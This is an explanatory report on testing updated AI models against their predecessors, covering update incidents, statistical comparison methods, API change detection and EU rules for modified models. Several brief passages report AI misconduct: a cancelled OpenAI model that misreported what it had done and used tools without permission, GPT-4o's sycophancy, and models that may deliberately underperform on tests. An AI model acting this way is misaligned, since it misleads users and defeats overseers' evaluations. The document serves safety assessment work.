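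On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. The model kept working, with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

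On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt telling the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no drop in performance. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

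A developer might well have classified a one-line change like this as the equivalent of level 1. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

### A new version that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems found in testing. It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but was more deceptive and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services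 even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the company wanted development to be safe internally as well as for users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Instead of releasing a corrected GPT-6.1, OpenAI turned to improving the safety of later models.

The comparison was possible because OpenAI already had a baseline. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, described a new set of alignment evaluations and reported that GPT-6 stayed within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That behavior deteriorated in the next version, so a good result for one version did not guarantee a good result for the next. The decision also fits the policy OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode, when it said that deception could block a release, but these reports do not establish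 that the earlier episode caused the later decision.

This is the clearest case of testing doing what an equivalency program should do. It is weaker evidence that a reduced program would be enough, because the failures were in behavior OpenAI already knew to measure. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" also does not make clear whether the model missed a fixed limit or was simply too much worse than GPT-6. A developer that wanted others to rely on its comparisons would have to publish the limit in advance.

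### What outsiders have measured

Researchers outside the companies can check a commercial service for changes by sending it the same prompts at different times. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known attempt, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability.

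The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the tests did not distinguish a model's ability from its habits. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The programs had mostly failed because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which the test did not remove before trying to run it. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which they attributed partly to GPT-4 being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

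The models in this dispute are obsolete, but the criticism applies to any comparison of versions. A change in style can look like a loss of ability if the scoring depends on style. It can also do damage. Customer software that expected plain code, for example, would have stopped working in June. A re-qualification therefore has to report changes in style and changes in ability separately, much as engineers try to tell whether a poor test result comes from a weaker material or a less skillful laboratory.

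A different kind of audit checks whether a company is serving the model it names. This is easiest with open-weight models, because anyone can download the original weights and run them as a reference. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin sampled replies from 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses where customers' programs send requests) for four of Meta's Llama models. They ran a statistical test on the text of the replies and found that 11 of the 31 endpoints gave a different distribution of replies from Meta's released weights.

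That does not mean the 11 providers were cheating or that their answers were worse. A provider may have rounded the weights to save money, changed a setting, or made an honest mistake like Anthropic's. But a safety result obtained with Meta's original weights would not automatically have applied to any of the 11. Outsiders have no reference weights for a closed model, so they can detect a change only by comparing replies from different dates, and they cannot tell whether the weights, the system prompt or the hardware caused it.

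### What a fixed recipe would have prevented

A process specification is good for preventing accidental departures from a known recipe, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether an intended change is harmful. The faults in OpenAI's and Anthropic's released products divide roughly into those caused by accidental departures and those caused by intended changes.

| Fault | Would a fixed recipe have prevented it? | What else would have helped |
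|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | No, the change in training was intended | A test for sycophancy |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Yes, if the recipe covered routing | Quality tests on the live service |
| Foreign characters in answers | Yes, if the recipe covered server settings | A check for unexpected characters |
| Most probable token dropped | Perhaps, if the recipe protected the workaround | Comparison with an exact calculation |
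| Shorter default reasoning | No, the change was intended | An agreed limit on lost quality |
| Reasoning cleared at every turn | Partly, since the code departed from its design | Tests of long sessions with a pause |
| Length limits in the system prompt | No, the change was intended | A broader set of coding tests |

The dropped token is the hardest case to classify. The engineers changed the software on purpose and had good reason to think the workaround was obsolete. A rule requiring anyone who removes a component to first repeat the tests that originally justified it would have drawn attention to the change. But those tests would have checked for the old fault, which the engineers had already fixed, and could easily have missed the new one.

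The third column is also written with more confidence than anyone could have had beforehand, because a test for stale sessions is easy to name after a bug in stale sessions. Each developer added the tests that its own failure had shown to be missing, which protects against a repeat but gives little protection against the next fault. OpenAI's expert testers are a partial exception, because they sensed a problem they were not looking for. Such open-ended testing is difficult to write into a reduced program with preset limits, but the GPT-4o case is a good reason to keep some of it and to let it block a release.

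These cases do not show how often updates fail, because companies rarely publish an account of an update that caused no trouble. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, but one in five is not a reliable failure rate, since the count leaves out the many smaller changes to prompts, settings and servers, as well as faults that nobody noticed. Users complain about flattery they find absurd, or Thai characters in an English answer, but someone who finds that a new version has begun to answer dangerous requests may be pleased and keep quiet. The published cases therefore probably under-represent the failures that matter most for safety.

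## Tests for comparing an updated model with its predecessor

A developer can test the new version of a model against the old one before release. Giving both versions the same prompts makes the comparison more precise than in composites testing, where engineers have to compare two different sets of coupons because each test breaks the coupon. But developers can also reuse the same prompts for update after update, which makes the results less trustworthy.

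### The same prompts for both versions

Suppose a developer sends 2,000 harmful requests to both versions of a model and counts each reply that complies as a failure.

| | New version declines | New version complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version declines | 1,962 | 18 | 1,980 |
| Old version complies | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 1,970 | 30 | 2,000 |

The failure rate rose by 0.5 percentage points, from 1.0% to 1.5%. Another 2,000 requests would give a somewhat different figure, so the developer calculates an upper limit that should exceed the true increase 95% of the time. The developer decided beforehand to accept the update if this limit is below 1 percentage point, the non-inferiority margin.

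The limit is the observed worsening plus 1.645 standard errors. The standard error depends on whether the developer treats the results as two separate samples or as pairs:

- separate samples: √[(0.010 × 0.990 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 2,000] = 0.351 points
- pairs: √[18 + 8 − (18 − 8)²/2,000] / 2,000 = 0.255 points

The upper limit is 1.08 points for separate samples and 0.92 points for pairs, so the update passes only if the developer uses the pairing.

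Pairing helps because requests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, express this as:

Var(new − old) = Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)

The more often the two versions fail on the same requests, the larger the covariance and the smaller the error in the difference. Pairing should therefore help more with light fine-tuning than with retraining from scratch, since Chang and colleagues found that retraining changes which prompts a model fails on.

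An update can pass this test and still be less safe than its predecessor, and the same table is fair evidence that this one is. If new failures and new fixes were equally likely, 18 or more of the 26 changed results would be failures only about 4% of the time. The update passes because the margin is generous. A rise of 1 point would double the failure rate from 1% to 2%, and a service that received a million such requests would give 10,000 more harmful replies. The statistics can show that the worsening is within the margin, but whoever sets the margin has to judge how much worsening is safe enough to accept.

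A stricter margin requires many more test requests. If the new version is in fact no worse and the two versions disagree on 1.3% of requests, as they do here, the developer needs about 800 requests for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin. With a 0.2-point margin, which would still let failures rise by a fifth, the developer needs about 20,000.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent draws from the population the developer cares about. Twenty rewordings of each of 100 requests provide much less information than 2,000 separate requests. The developer must also grade both versions by the same method. Even then, a pass covers only requests of this kind on this serving stack. The test would not reveal failures like those Dubiński and colleagues found, which appeared only when a prompt resembled the fine-tuning data.

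The formulas also rely on a normal approximation, which Zhang and colleagues warn is not a strict guarantee for a finite sample. They offer a bound that assumes only that examples are independent and scores fall within a known range. For the table above, this bound gives an upper limit of about 6 points instead of 0.92. Under the same bound, even a version with no observed worsening would need about 60,000 requests to meet the 1-point margin. When they applied their procedure to a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time because there was too little data to certify a new one. They also describe exact tests for certain kinds of score, which can need much less data.

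### Many capabilities at once

An update can improve a model's average score and still make it worse in one language or for one kind of request. Zhang and colleagues call such subsets slices, and propose that the developer set a tolerance for each slice before testing. If the new version fails the test, the developer keeps the old one.

In one simulation, an update had a true loss of 2.2 points on one slice, where the tolerance was 2 points, and improved on every other slice. With 512 examples per slice, three possible release rules accepted this harmful update at very different rates.

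| Rule for release | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss is within tolerance on every slice | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No slice shows a statistically significant excess loss | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
| Data show that the loss is within tolerance on every slice | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

A developer that tests each slice for statistically significant harm usually corrects for the number of slices to avoid false alarms. The correction requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice, so a harmful update passes more easily as the number of slices grows. The standard equivalency test for composites has the same weakness.

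Requiring proof on every slice needs no correction for the number of slices. An update that does harm on one slice has to pass that slice's test, and at the 5% level it does so at most 5% of the time, however many other slices there are. But a good update also has to pass every test. If it has a 95% chance of passing on each of 32 independent slices, it passes all of them only 19% of the time. A developer that wants to protect many capabilities separately therefore needs a large number of prompts for each, which reduces the saving from re-qualification.

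### Testing whether two models are the same

Some tests check for any difference between two models' outputs, whether or not quality or safety has declined. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents the test used in the audit of commercial Llama endpoints described earlier. It tests the hypothesis that, for every prompt in the test, both models have the same probability of giving each possible reply.

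The tester collects several replies to each prompt from both models. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same character or token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages:

discrepancy = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

Suppose both versions answer a prompt with one word. The old version answers "No" 70% of the time and "Yes" 30% of the time, while the new version answers "No" 90% of the time and "Yes" 10% of the time. Two replies from the old version match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and two from the new version match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. One reply from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The discrepancy is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08, compared with zero for identical models.

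To judge whether an observed difference could be due to chance, the tester pools both models' replies, randomly splits them into two groups, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If the observed difference is larger than about 95% of those from the random splits, the models fail the test.

The example also shows why an intended improvement fails the test, which measures how different the replies are but not which are better. If "No" declines a harmful request, the new version is safer. A change in the opposite direction, from 90% to 70%, would be dangerous but would give the same discrepancy of 0.08.

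A developer also cannot easily confine a change to the prompts it is meant to affect. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it on continuing Wikipedia articles. After a single pass through those examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

The size of the discrepancy is only a rough guide to its importance. Across pairs of Llama services and reference models, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the difference in programming accuracy. Because a program can be wrong in many ways, some pairs had similar accuracy even though they wrote very different code.

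Later methods detect smaller changes at much lower cost. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and record the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages over several requests. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

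In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method scored an altered model as more different than an unaltered copy about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for Gao and colleagues' test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but none confirmed any.

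Many services do not reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the answer. They set the model to always choose the most likely token, send random prompts three times each, and keep those that produce different answers. Even a tiny change to the weights can break such a tie, after which the model always gives the same answer. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the output text. They tested it on 131 endpoints.

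These sensitive tests suit changes to how a model is served that are not supposed to affect its behavior, such as a move to new hardware. Engineers compare the infrared spectra of two batches of prepreg for a similar purpose. A mismatch prompts the developer to investigate and perhaps run a full set of safety evaluations, but does not show that anything is wrong.

Exact equality can be too strict a test even for serving changes, because harmless differences in arithmetic also alter the replies. Gao and colleagues therefore accepted an endpoint if it matched the reference model at either of two common levels of numerical precision. A developer could likewise approve several serving configurations in advance.

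A pass can also mean very little if the test rarely detects changes. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, with about ten replies per prompt, their test detected quantization and watermarking (a hidden pattern in word choice that identifies a text's source) with a median probability of 77%. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the same kind of test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag an unchanged model just as often. Different serving software also produced large discrepancies between copies of the same model. Before relying on a pass, a developer should deliberately make changes of the size it worries about and measure how often the test detects them.

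*DiFR* (2025) describes another test, which requires a trusted copy of the model. It ranks each reply from a service against about 100 replies from the trusted copy, according to the probabilities the copy assigns them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. This test also shows whether the service matches the trusted copy, not whether an intended change is safe.

### Errors that the old version did not make

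A stable average can hide new failures, as in the quantization experiment described earlier. If the new version in the first example had fixed all 20 old failures and introduced 20 others, the observed worsening would be zero. The upper limit would be about 0.52 points, so the update would pass a 1-point margin even though every failure was new.

A developer can instead count the cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. In the original example there are 18, or 0.9% of the 1,980 requests that the old version declined. The count matters to customers who have built software around the old version's behavior, because eight improvements elsewhere do not fix the 18 new failures. There are also few enough cases for people to read them all and judge how serious each one is. An average counts each reply equally, but one usable recipe for a nerve agent would be more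 worrying than 18 slightly too helpful answers about lock-picking.

Some apparent new errors are due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model complies half the time with each of 40 borderline requests. If the developer runs the unchanged model twice, about ten requests will appear to be new failures and another ten will appear to be fixed. The developer should therefore run the old version twice to see how many "new" errors appear without any update. Collecting several replies per prompt would also help distinguish requests that the new version handles less safely from those that were always borderline.

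Even a rule that forbids new errors leaves some uncertainty about how often they occur. If the developer finds none in 2,000 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce 1,500 new errors.

Comparing the two versions' answers with each other first can also save a lot of grading. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) points out that a case adds nothing to the difference between the versions' error rates when both give the same answer, whatever the correct answer is. If the versions disagree on less than 1% of cases, their error rates cannot differ by more than 1 percentage point, and the developer can establish this without grading any answers. If they disagree more often, graders need to check only the disagreements.

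This works well when the answer is a simple category, such as "allow" or "block". It is less useful for essays or programs, because two versions rarely produce identical text even when their answers are equally good. For these, the developer would first need a reliable way to sort each reply into a category, such as "complied" or "refused".

### Choosing and judging an update on the same data

The calculations so far assume that the developer chose one update before seeing the test results, but developers often train several candidates, test them all, and release the one with the best score. That score then overstates the model's performance, because luck probably contributed to it.

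In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how much this matters, using 76 real datasets, 1,400 artificial tasks, and relatively small models that classify rows of a table. For each decision, a program typically chose the best of 173 candidate updates. Sunaryono then checked the chosen update on data that had not been used to choose it.

The simplest rule accepted any update that scored better than the old model on the data used to choose it. Depending on the collection of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were either no better than the old model or worse. Among updates that appeared to gain half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false improvements.

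BRIDGE is a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting a proposed update. It divides the data into three parts, chooses the best candidate on two of them, and scores that candidate on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for scoring. It then resamples the combined results 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain could vary by chance, and accepts an update only if the 5th percentile of the gain is above half a point. With this rule, false improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7% of accepted updates.

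Sunaryono also tested each part of the gate separately. On 11 datasets not used to develop the gate, the simple rule had a false-improvement rate of 19.1%. Separating choice from scoring alone reduced the rate to 10.8%, requiring a gain of half a point reduced it to 10.2%, and allowing for chance variation reduced it to 7.0%. All three together reduced it to 1.1%.

The gate also rejected many good updates. Per 100 decisions on the same 11 datasets, the simple rule accepted 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE accepted 24.9. That may be acceptable for a developer with a reliable old version to fall back on, but it is less so when the old version has a dangerous fault that needs a quick repair.

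Ordinary significance tests gave less protection. McNemar's test, the usual test for counts such as the 18 new failures and eight fixes above, had a false-improvement rate of 12.0% on the 11 datasets when it was run on the same data used to choose the update. This was partly because it tested simple accuracy, whereas Sunaryono judged the updates by a different score. Setting aside some data purely for judging lowered the rate to 1.3% or 3.2%, depending on how much was set aside, but accepted fewer updates than BRIDGE. Judging an update on data that wasn't used to choose it is therefore more important than using BRIDGE in particular.

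BRIDGE also differs from a non-inferiority test because it requires a gain instead of limiting a loss. A safety patch might need both, with a clear gain on the fault it is meant to fix and no more than a small loss elsewhere. Sunaryono did not test language models and leaves a guarantee covering a whole series of updates to future work. Without that guarantee, losses that are acceptable in each update could still add up.

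Reusing one test set for successive updates creates a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed. When they tested every candidate on the same data at the usual 5% level and released one that passed, they released a harmful model 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

The correction makes it harder for acceptable updates to pass. Suppose the developer in the first example wants to use its 2,000 requests to test 20 planned candidates. The allowed chance of wrongly passing each candidate falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.807. The upper limit for the same update rises from 0.92 to about 1.2 points, so the update now fails the 1-point margin.

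Even this correction assumes that the developer chose all the candidates before seeing any results. If engineers use the results of a failed test to repair an update, Zhang and colleagues require new data or a plan for repeated testing set out in advance. Otherwise, the repaired model may improve more on the test prompts than on the underlying problem, as happened when Anthropic trained a model on dilemmas similar to those in its tests.

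Composites engineers largely avoid this problem because they break new coupons in every program. A developer can do something similar by writing a new set of prompts for each major update and keeping it sealed. The comparison loses no precision, since the old version can answer the new prompts too.

### Updates certified in advance

All these methods test an update after the developer has made it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead calculate how far the weights may move before the model could break a stated requirement. The developer can then train on any data by any method, as long as the weights stay within those limits.

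The requirement might be at least 90% accuracy on the old task. The method gives each weight a permitted range around its current value, and these ranges together form a box. To check a box, the method calculates the lowest and highest output that any weights inside it could produce. If a weight may vary from 1.9 to 2.1 and its input is 3, their product must lie between 5.7 and 6.3. The method calculates such ranges layer by layer, ending with the model's final scores.

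For each test example, the method then compares the lowest possible score for the correct answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer still scores higher, every model in the box gets that example right. The share of such examples is a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the test data. An optimization procedure enlarges the box while trying to keep this minimum above the requirement, and a final calculation checks the result. During later training, the program moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

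The guarantee covers every combination of weights inside the box, whereas the separate limits in a carbon-fiber recipe do not guarantee every combination of settings. It is also stronger than a limit on how much a model may differ from the original, because the method has checked what the permitted changes could do.

The test examples are only a sample, so the method adds a safety allowance. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the allowance is about 1.2 points, so the guaranteed accuracy on the sample must be at least 91.2% to support a claim of 90% overall. That claim applies to average accuracy on the specified task, for inputs drawn from the same population. It does not apply to individual answers or any other behavior, and the model may still learn the new task poorly.

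The method has worked only at small scale. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified all the weights of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. For photographs, they certified only a classifier that used the output of a larger pretrained network, which they left unchanged. For language, they used fixed numerical representations of text from commercial models and certified a single added layer that detected hate speech or classified text as positive or negative. The guarantees on the old tasks were useful, and accuracy on the new tasks sometimes matched that of ordinary methods.

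The method is difficult to apply to larger networks because the ranges it calculates widen at every layer. It must allow for the worst case at each step, even if no single set of weights could produce all those worst cases together. In a deep network, the early layers may have to stay almost fixed to keep the final ranges narrow enough, which leaves little room for a useful update. Developers are therefore more likely to succeed in certifying updates to a small filter that screens a chatbot's inputs than updates to the chatbot itself.

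## What the law allows: reduced assessment of modified AI models

Aviation regulators decided long ago which changes to composites need a full assessment. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have begun to write similar rules for updates to AI models. The closest to an equivalency program is a European provision for "similarly safe or safer" models.

### The full process and when an update triggers it

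The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

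A company can use a voluntary code to show that it meets these duties. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out its chapter on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and notes that Meta had not signed by August 2025. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act.

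Before releasing a model, a signatory identifies its systemic risks. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. The company analyzes each risk with evaluations and written scenarios, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has already published or reported and allowing a safety margin. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. It sends the results in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

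Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, which would be slow for a company that changes its model every few weeks. They therefore let a developer reuse any part of a model's earlier assessment that is still appropriate.

The developer must repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. Further training, new tools or more computation per answer can have this effect if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

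The rule depends heavily on the word "materially". OpenAI expected the effects of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so a developer in its position might not have thought it needed a full assessment. The Code partly compensates by requiring lighter tests at points that the developer chooses and justifies in advance, such as after a given amount of extra training. The Model Report must also list foreseeable conditions under which the safety case would no longer hold, and outline how the developer plans to change the model over the next six months. The outline resembles a prepreg supplier's Advance Change Notice, except that the AI Office does not have to approve it.

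### What a reference model must have gone through

A developer can reduce the work further by comparing a new model with a "safe reference model". It compares them separately for each systemic risk, so a model might qualify for reduced assessment of weapons risks but not of cyberattack risks.

Campos, who founded the risk-management organization SaferAI, illustrates the provision's purpose with Anthropic's Claude models. If Anthropic shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it should have little extra to do for those two. An updated version of a model can also use the provision, because the Code treats each version as a separate model when it compares models. But the conditions better suit a less capable model in the same family, so an update that makes a model more capable will often fail them.

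The reference model must meet three requirements:

- It has completed the full process with acceptable risks, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model released before the Code's publication on July 10, 2025, is exempt from this requirement.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

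The exemption for older models allows a baseline that may never have gone through the equivalent of a qualification. Those models do have a record of public use, and a new frontier model would score too high to use one as its reference. But a small model released today might match one, and the comparison would then depend on whatever tests the developer chose to run before the Code existed.

The Code does not directly address whether a model that qualified by comparison can serve as the reference for the next one. If it could, small differences could add up over successive models, which is the problem that Ward and colleagues' periodic tests address for prepreg. The better reading seems to be that it cannot, because a reference model must have completed the full process, and parts of that process are "exempted and/or reduced" for models that qualify by comparison.

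### Evidence for each condition

A new model must meet three conditions to count as similarly safe or safer. Under the first, the developer must identify the model's risks and not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario in which it could cause the harm. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contains sample scenarios, including one in which someone with basic knowledge of biology gets step-by-step help producing a dangerous pathogen.

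Good evidence would be a list of everything the update changes, including training data, tools, permissions and expected users, with an explanation of why none of these changes creates a new way for harm to occur. For example, giving the model permission to run programs on a user's computer could create a new scenario for cyberattacks even if the weights stayed the same.

The foreseeability condition becomes stricter as researchers discover more failures. Few developers would have foreseen emergent misalignment before Betley and colleagues reported it, but a developer that trained a model on insecure code now would have much less excuse for not foreseeing it. The condition still cannot cover the first failure of a new kind.

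The next condition is that the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on every relevant, quick-to-run benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks). The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

Composites engineers worry about a loss of strength, but with AI models the concern is a gain in capability, because a more capable model could give an attacker more help. Careless testing makes a model look safer, because software bugs, badly written prompts and refusals to answer all lower its score. Some models may also recognize a test and deliberately underperform. Samwald and colleagues therefore require test teams to draw out a model's full abilities, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools, and to have the resources to find such bugs and refusals.

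The requirement that all scores meet the limit is also harder to satisfy than it looks. Suppose a developer runs an unchanged model twice on ten benchmarks of 200 questions, and the model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly. The difference between the two scores on one benchmark then has a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points:

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.049

If the permitted margin is 1 point, the second run passes any one benchmark about 60% of the time and all ten less than 1% of the time. Passing all ten 95% of the time would require a margin of more than 12 points, which is too large to call negligible. Keeping the margin at 1 point would instead require more than 30,000 questions per benchmark. The noise is usually smaller in practice, because models answer many questions the same way every time. The Code gives no figure for "negligible", so the developer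 should choose one before seeing the scores.

Low scores on tests of ability are also weak evidence of whether a model will use its abilities harmfully. The fine-tuned models that Qi and colleagues studied could easily have met this condition, because a model can stop refusing harmful requests without gaining any new knowledge.

Such changes fall under the last condition. The developer must not know of any difference in the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably foresee would materially increase the risk, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has materially increased. In METR's example, the developer also looks for differences in how it deploys the model. Useful evidence would include a paired test of refusals with a preset margin, attempts to defeat the safeguards, and tests with prompts that resemble the new training data.

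The condition's weakness is that a developer that tests less will know of fewer differences. As in the standard equivalency test, the two models are presumed similar until evidence shows otherwise. The Code limits this problem by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, and a wider safety margin where measurements are uncertain or information is missing. Campos also argues that the Code is hard to game because each specific measure serves a broader commitment. A developer that deliberately avoided looking for differences could hardly claim to have kept its risks acceptable. A margin test would still be stronger, because it would put the burden of proof on the developer.

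### What the developer may then skip

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own evaluations | Required | Required |
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | Required, unless an early search finds nobody qualified | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated Model Report every six months | Generally required for the developer's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
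| Published summary of the Model Report | Required where needed to assess or reduce risk | Not required |
| Model Report to the AI Office | Required | Required, with reasons why both models qualify |

An equivalency program for composites reduces the testing but keeps the inspectors and witnesses. The Code does nearly the opposite, since most of what it removes is outside scrutiny. METR interprets the provision more broadly, with the developer also running lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within established bounds. If the model does not qualify for reduced assessment of a systemic risk, that risk still gets a full assessment.

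The case for the exemption is that qualified outside evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on the most capable models. This argument is persuasive for a smaller version of a model they have already examined, but less so for an update that may have changed the model's tendencies, because outside evaluators might notice something the developer's staff did not think to test.

The research organization interface's *Position Statement*, from the final round of drafting, called for outside assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. It argued that reliable demand would encourage new evaluation organizations and lower the cost of assessments. The final Code has a comparable exemption for unsuccessful searches, but it also exempts similarly safe models.

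Nobody outside the company has to agree that a model qualifies before its release. The AI Office receives the developer's reasons and can dispute them, but disputing them takes expert staff. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident reveals an unacceptable risk, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the evaluations and reports it skipped. That is a long time for a product that the developer may replace sooner. But the developer cannot use this time to put off dealing with a danger it already knows about. If the same incident gives reasonable grounds to doubt the newer model, the developer must reassess it, and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

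### A third of the original compute

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission presumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

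According to *EU Commission* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, the new provider's duties cover only its modification. Orrick also notes that the threshold does not apply to the original developer, whose later fine-tuning remains part of the same model's lifecycle. An original developer therefore cannot avoid a new assessment on the grounds that an update used little compute. Under the Code, it still has to determine whether the change is material.

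For everyone else, the threshold is very high. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text. If the original developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a company that fine-tuned all its weights would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of insecure code probably contain only a few million tokens. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold.

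Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behavior has changed. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning on ten harmful examples would fall below the threshold, although it removed most of the model's refusals. A very long but harmless round of training could exceed the threshold, but that error would cost money without reducing safety.

Compute is more defensible for assigning legal responsibility. A company can estimate it before training begins, and a small business that adapts a model for its customers can be fairly sure it will not take on the duties of a frontier developer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a similar reason, that not every modification should count as a new model. But the FAQ treats the threshold as the specific test for becoming a provider, whereas Technology's Legal Edge describes a case-by-case judgment in which compute only creates a presumption. Under the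 FAQ's test, a company that deliberately removed a model's safeguards by training it on a few examples would not become its provider.

The Code partly fills this gap by making the original developer responsible for safeguards that are robust enough against foreseeable attacks, including fine-tuning attacks. Meeting this requirement is easier for a developer that controls access to its model than for one that publishes the weights.

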